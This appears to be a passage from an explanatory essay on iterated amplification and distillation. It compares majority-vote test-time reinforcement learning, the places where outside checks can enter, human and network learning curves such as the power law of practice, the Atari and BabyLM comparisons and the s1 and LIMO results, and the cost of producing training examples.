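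A model can become more accurate than the majority vote that determines its rewards, perhaps partly because the rewards are often right even when the vote is wrong. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 14, which the model gives in 10 per cent of its attempts. Its most common answer is 17, at 15 per cent, and the remaining attempts are scattered over other wrong answers. Training wrongly rewards 17 and fails to reward 14, but it correctly gives no reward to the other 75 per cent of attempts. If the model learns sounder habits from many questions, its most common answer may then change on some that it used to get wrong.

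Critics of the method have focused on the questions where this doesn't happen. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which a popular wrong answer wins the vote, earns the reward, and so becomes more popular. Suppose the wrong answer, 17, starts with 50 per cent of the attempts and the right answer, 14, with 40 per cent. If each update doubles the odds of the winner, 17 rises to 67, 80 and then 89 per cent, while 14 falls to 9 per cent. The vote is then removing information that the model originally had. The paper's remedy is to put an outside check back into the loop by checking answers with tools, which can correct the popular mistake.

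Taking more attempts is no substitute. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a model whose favourite answer is wrong from a vote that goes wrong by chance because it includes too few attempts. If only two answers are possible, the chance that the vote is right changes as follows:

| Share of attempts that are right | Vote of 5 attempts | Vote of 101 attempts |
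|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 2% |

A vote over more samples nearly always selects the model's most common answer, which helps a lot if that answer is right and hurts if it is wrong. Without an outside check, nobody can tell which row of the table a question belongs to.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that majority voting reduces all the attempts to one label and ignores how they were distributed. A result of 51 to 49 produces the same label as 100 to 0. H would lose the margin, which is a clue about which questions to split further.

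### Where a check can enter

When comparing two transport designs, H could use records to get true answers to some of the smallest questions, such as how many people use the current buses and what a similar tram line cost to build. These answers serve the same purpose as the look-ups in the shuffling task. They keep the final answer accurate only if H combines them correctly, and few people know a rule for predicting tram passengers from bus counts that is as reliable as applying σ²² twice.

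Forecasts of that kind have to be checked against actual results. A final result can expose an error in the facts, the splitting or X's copying, but it gives little help in locating the error, which is one reason AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games. A city can't build millions of tram lines, and each one takes about ten years to produce a result. Developers could instead give the composite the plans for lines that opened long ago and compare its forecasts with what happened. They would have to make sure that X's training data didn't include the outcomes, or X would pass by recalling them.

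Other parts of the answer cannot be checked against a later result. Whether shorter journeys for commuters are worth more than quieter streets for residents depends on what people value. Christiano and colleagues intend X to learn this from how H combines the subanswers, and they say that no external measure of a good answer exists. If H weighs the considerations carelessly, neither the passenger counts nor the completed tram line will reveal the mistake. The best available check is probably more human judgement, for example from people who live on the affected streets, or from the same person after studying the transcript for longer.

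The lack of an outside check doesn't necessarily increase what distillation loses, but it leaves the composite's consistent mistakes uncorrected. The size of this disadvantage compared with human practice depends on the skill. A Go player finds out who won within hours, but a transport planner may see only a handful of lines open in a career, each years after the decisions that shaped it, and so gets little more correction from practice than X does.

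## Learning curves compared: how much practice people and networks need

A Go professional may play a few thousand serious games in a career, while AlphaGo Zero played 29 million. Comparisons like this make networks look like very slow learners, but they are hard to interpret because a game, a repetition and a training example are different units, and the best-known figures for people mostly describe a different kind of learning. Slow learning would be a problem for distillation if examples were scarce.

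### What repetition does for people

People get faster with practice in a regular way, known as the power law of practice. Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, write it as

T = B·N⁻ᵃ,

where T is the time a task takes, N is how many times the person has done it, B is the time on the first attempt, and a is the rate of improvement. If a is 0.3, every doubling of practice cuts the time by about 19 per cent. The second attempt therefore helps as much, in proportion, as the thousand attempts between the 1,000th and the 2,000th.

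In one experiment that fits the law, people saw a row of ten lights and pressed the buttons matching those that were on. There are 1,023 possible patterns, and the curve covers 76,725 trials, or 75 for each pattern. Rosenbloom and Newell explain the curve by proposing that people learn groups of lights as units. People learn any particular state of two neighbouring lights early because it comes up in about a quarter of trials, but later gains come slowly because a particular pattern of all ten comes up once in 1,023 trials.

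This curve measures speed on a task the person can already do correctly. Training changes how often a network that answers directly is right, but not how long it takes to answer. So plotting the two curves on one graph wouldn't show whether the person or the network learns faster.

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, looked at how many repetitions people need before they stop working an answer out. His subjects judged equations such as A + 2 = C, which is true because C is two letters after A. They started by counting through the alphabet. Over 12 sessions they saw 80 such equations 72 times each. For true equations that add 2, Logan's fitted curve is 384 + 2,052·N⁻⁰·³¹⁷ milliseconds, where 384 is the floor that the times approach:

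| Times the person has seen the equation | Time to respond (ms) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,436 |
| 2 | 2,031 |
| 10 | 1,373 |
| 36 | 1,043 |
| 72 | 913 |

The first repetition saves 405 milliseconds, and the last 36 together save 130.

In this task, each letter counted typically adds 400 to 500 milliseconds. By the twelfth session, Logan's subjects took hardly longer to add 5 than to add 2, which suggests that they were remembering the answers. They then had a session with letters from the other half of the alphabet, and each count again took about 400 milliseconds. They had learned the answers to 80 equations over thousands of trials, but very little about adding numbers to letters in general.

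In Logan's theory, every encounter with a problem leaves a separate memory. When the problem returns, all these memories race against the slow method, and the person gives whichever answer arrives first. The more memories there are, the faster the fastest one is likely to be. On this account, practice makes the slow method unnecessary without compiling it into a faster one.

Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, agrees about the shift to memory but not about the race. He taught people an invented operation in which 4 # 17 means taking 4 from 17, adding 1, and adding the result to 17, which gives 31. By about the 60th exposure to each problem, they had switched completely to remembering the answer. The power law fitted the calculating times and the remembering times separately but not combined, so Rickard concluded that people choose one method at the start of each attempt. *Scrutinizing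 Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks* rejects the shift and argues that practised people still count, only very fast. That would be closer to Anderson's account of practice, but it leaves open why the speed didn't carry over to new letters.

If Logan is right, human practice resembles distillation more closely than Anderson's theory suggests, because the learner ends up with pairs of questions and answers. But it also becomes a less encouraging precedent, because X has to find where an item goes in a shuffle it has never seen, and Logan's subjects couldn't do the equivalent. The 72 repetitions therefore aren't directly comparable to the tens of millions of examples that X needed in the 2018 experiments, since X had to learn something different.

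People, like X, can even become automatic at answers they haven't worked out. *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic* reports that people who learned six of these facts by rote reached, in a single session, the same degree of automaticity that others had reached after 12 sessions on 40 facts. Much of that difference probably comes from the shorter list, since the rate of learning depended on how often people saw each fact, not on how many facts there were.

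Whole skills take much longer than single answers. Anderson put the minimum for reasonable proficiency in any significant cognitive skill at 100 hours.

### Two hours of Atari

Video games allow a fairer comparison, because people and networks can play the same game and both have to cope with new situations. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, paid people to play one of four games for at least 15 minutes and told them little more than which keys to use. Within a few minutes, people passed the score a network reached after 115 hours. In three games they reached the level of a professional tester who had trained for two hours. In two games they beat the score the network reached after 920 hours.

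The researchers had picked those two games because people were known to do better than the network at them, and the other two because the network was known to do better. Their graphs also show each person's best score so far, whereas the tester's score is an average over 20 games, so people look a little better than they were. The larger problem, which the researchers raise themselves, is that people start with a working visual system, while the network has to learn to see.

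Another experiment suggests how much prior knowledge helps people learn. People needed about two minutes to learn a simple game in which a robot climbs ladders and avoids fire to reach a princess. According to MIT Technology Review (2018), the best learning algorithm needed about four million key presses, or 37 hours of play. When researchers redrew the game so that some of what people know about the world no longer applied, people needed over 20 minutes. This reduced the gap from a factor of about 1,100 to at most about 110, and people still had knowledge that no redrawing could remove.

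The useful knowledge seems to be quite general. In the game Frostbite, Tsividis and colleagues blurred the birds and fish so that players couldn't recognise them, and first-game scores hardly changed (417 points, against 356 normally). Knowing what a bird is doesn't tell a player whether a bird in the game is food or a threat. However, with no extra practice, reading the instruction manual raised the first score to 1,848, and watching somebody else play for 86 seconds raised it to 1,144.

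Networks have also improved, and no longer need hundreds of hours of play to compete with a person who has had two. Researchers now test them on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games in which an agent gets 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 per cent and a person with similar practice is 100. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports an average of 110.4 per cent for one model that plays all the games, and 114.2 for an earlier agent called STORM. An average can hide poor results on some games, since 210 per cent on one game and 10 per cent on another also average 110. *JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second kind of average that gives more weight to the games an agent plays badly.

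These agents mostly did this by replacing play with computation. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that the agent uses its real play to learn a model of the game, then does its trial and error inside that model. The two hours of play don't include this simulated practice. Lim and colleagues list agents that need between 7 and 168 hours on a powerful graphics processor to learn from two hours of play. Iterated amplification similarly uses computation, running the composite to get training answers that experience can't supply.

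### Words and worked solutions

The gap is much bigger in language. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words, a generous estimate of what a child has heard by the age of 13, or to 10 million in a harder category. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, hundreds of thousands of times the larger limit. Small models trained within the BabyLM limits learn a good deal of English grammar but not much about the world. In the 2024 round, the organisers found that entries using more computation tended to score higher with the same number of words, so computation can partly replace data here too.

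After pretraining, a network can improve with very few examples. In 2025 two projects, s1 and LIMO, each trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on a small set of carefully chosen problems with long written solutions. The s1 project used 1,000 problems, and its model's score on AIME 2024 rose from about 27 to 50 per cent. Training instead on the full pool of 59,000 problems from which the researchers had chosen the 1,000 gave a score only about three points higher.

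LIMO trained a model on 817 problems and argued that the examples mainly showed it how to use knowledge it already had. The paper's own comparison supports this, since the newer Qwen model scored well over 50 per cent on AIME 2024 after training on these examples, while an older one of the same size scored around 10 per cent. Some of the test problems may also have been in the newer model's pretraining data, because it came out months after the competition.

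X is unlikely to learn from so few examples. These models learned to write out long solutions, each of which gave them thousands of tokens to learn from, whereas X gets only a short answer per example. When Yu and colleagues trained a model to answer school mathematics questions directly, it learned nothing from over 7,000 examples.

### What each count leaves out

| Learner and task | Reported amount | What the figure leaves out |
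|---|---|---|
| Adults, invented arithmetic | About 60 exposures per problem | Years of ordinary arithmetic |
| Adults, Atari | 15 minutes | Everything they had learned about objects and goals |
| Recent agents, Atari 100k | Two hours per game | Practice inside the learned model |
| Child, first language | Under 100 million words | Sights, sounds, and people who respond |
| Pretrained model, competition mathematics | 817 to 1,000 solutions | Pretraining on trillions of tokens |
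| X in the 2018 experiments | Tens of millions of questions | Almost nothing, since it started from random weights |

A 30-year-old has been awake for about 175,000 hours. If we count those hours as practice, a person needs far more than 15 minutes to learn an Atari game, and if we don't, we should presumably leave out a network's pretraining as well. Evolution is even harder to count, because it shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years and there is no agreed way to convert that into a number of examples. Pretraining gives a network some of what people get from evolution and some of what they get from childhood, so it has no exact human counterpart.

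The last row therefore probably overstates how many examples a future X would need. A pretrained X would start with a lot of knowledge, though the failures at two-step questions and school mathematics suggest that this knowledge doesn't automatically produce direct answers.

### Working out a budget

For distillation, the number of examples matters only because of the work needed to produce them. Suppose X needs N training questions, and answering each one takes c calls to X and h decisions by the human, who writes the subquestions and the final answer. If the human makes every decision, producing the answers takes N·c calls to X and N·h human decisions. If a model H′ takes over after learning from M questions that the human answered, it takes roughly N·(c + h) model calls and only M·h human decisions.

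Take 10 million questions with three subquestions each, so c is 3 and h is 4. Assume a decision takes a minute, people earn $30 an hour, and a call to either model costs a tenth of a cent. Training the networks costs extra.

| | Human answers every question | H′ learns from 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to X | 30 million | 30 million |
| Decisions by H′ | None | 40 million |
| Human decisions | 40 million | 40,000 |
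| Human working time | 667,000 hours | 667 hours |
| Total cost | About $20 million | About $90,000 |

If X learned as much from 100,000 questions as it previously did from 10 million, the cost would drop from $20 million to about $200,000 without H′, and from $90,000 to about $21,000 with it. Nearly all of that $21,000 would pay for the human's 667 hours. So the number of examples X needs is a serious problem only when a person has to work on every one. With H′ in place, the number of examples H′ needs matters more.

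That number could be large. In the 2018 experiments, H′ imitated a short program, and a few thousand calls were enough. A person weighing up transport plans is much harder to predict. If H′ needed a million questions instead of 10,000, the human work would cost $2 million. The s1 and LIMO results give some reason to hope for a smaller number, because H′, like those models, writes out steps and could start from a pretrained model.

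Copying reduces the practice needed per copy even further. Each person learning Logan's 80 equations has to go through the sessions, whereas developers train X once and can run as many copies as they can afford. If a million copies use what X learned from 10 million questions, that is ten questions per copy.

Scarcity can still come back in several ways:

- **Large trees.** The budget assumes that X can already answer the subquestions. If it can't, and H′ has to split every question through five levels, each question takes 243 calls to X and 484 decisions by H′. Ten million questions would then cost about $7.3 million instead of $70,000 in calls.
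- **Human review.** If people spend ten minutes checking 1 per cent of the answers, that adds nearly 17,000 hours, or 25 times the work that went into teaching H′.
- **Slow experiments.** A trial of a new fertiliser takes a growing season. Twenty rounds that each depend on the last trial's results would take twenty years, however cheap the computing.

All the human judgement in the 10 million answers comes from only 10,000 worked questions. If the person forgot to ask about maintenance costs in those, H′ will probably not ask about them in the other 10 million either.

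### Does slow learning mean shallow learning?

Even if examples are easy to produce, needing so many of them may be a sign that a network doesn't understand the subject. Somebody who understands a subject can learn a lot from one case, because they can see which of their ideas it rules out. On this view, a network that needs a million cases has probably learned many local patterns, and its answers will fail when those patterns change.

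Some evidence for this comes from *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), which describes people and reasoning models exploring unfamiliar environments. People moved more quickly than the models from random clicks to predictable, apparently purposeful actions. This evidence is indirect, since an agent that keeps pressing the same useless key is also predictable. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* makes a related criticism of language models, which still don't learn an entirely new domain as efficiently as one would hope after practising a huge number of tasks. Mathematicians, by contrast, learn new concepts more easily because of the ones they already know.

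The number of examples is a poor measure of how deep the learning is. Logan's subjects needed only 72 repetitions, but what they learned applied only to the letters they had practised. The networks that learned nine-digit multiplication and chess needed far more examples, but both could handle problems they had never seen. LIMO's 817 examples helped one model much more than another, so what a learner gets from each example depends heavily on what it already knew. According to the essay on continual learning, a model can reach new insights in an area even if a mathematician would have learned it more efficiently.

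Logan's extra session with new letters is a better test than counting examples. Developers could test X the same way by training it on transport questions from some cities, then giving it questions from cities with very different streets and budgets and comparing its answers with the composite's. If X does about as well on the new cities, it has learned something general, however many examples that took.

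The worry applies more strongly to correcting mistakes. The people who read the Frostbite manual changed how they played after a few paragraphs. X learns from training examples, so correcting a rule means training it on a new set of answers. At the prices above, replacing 100,000 answers would cost about $700 in calls. But a person first has to spend time noticing that the rule is wrong and working out which answers it affected.
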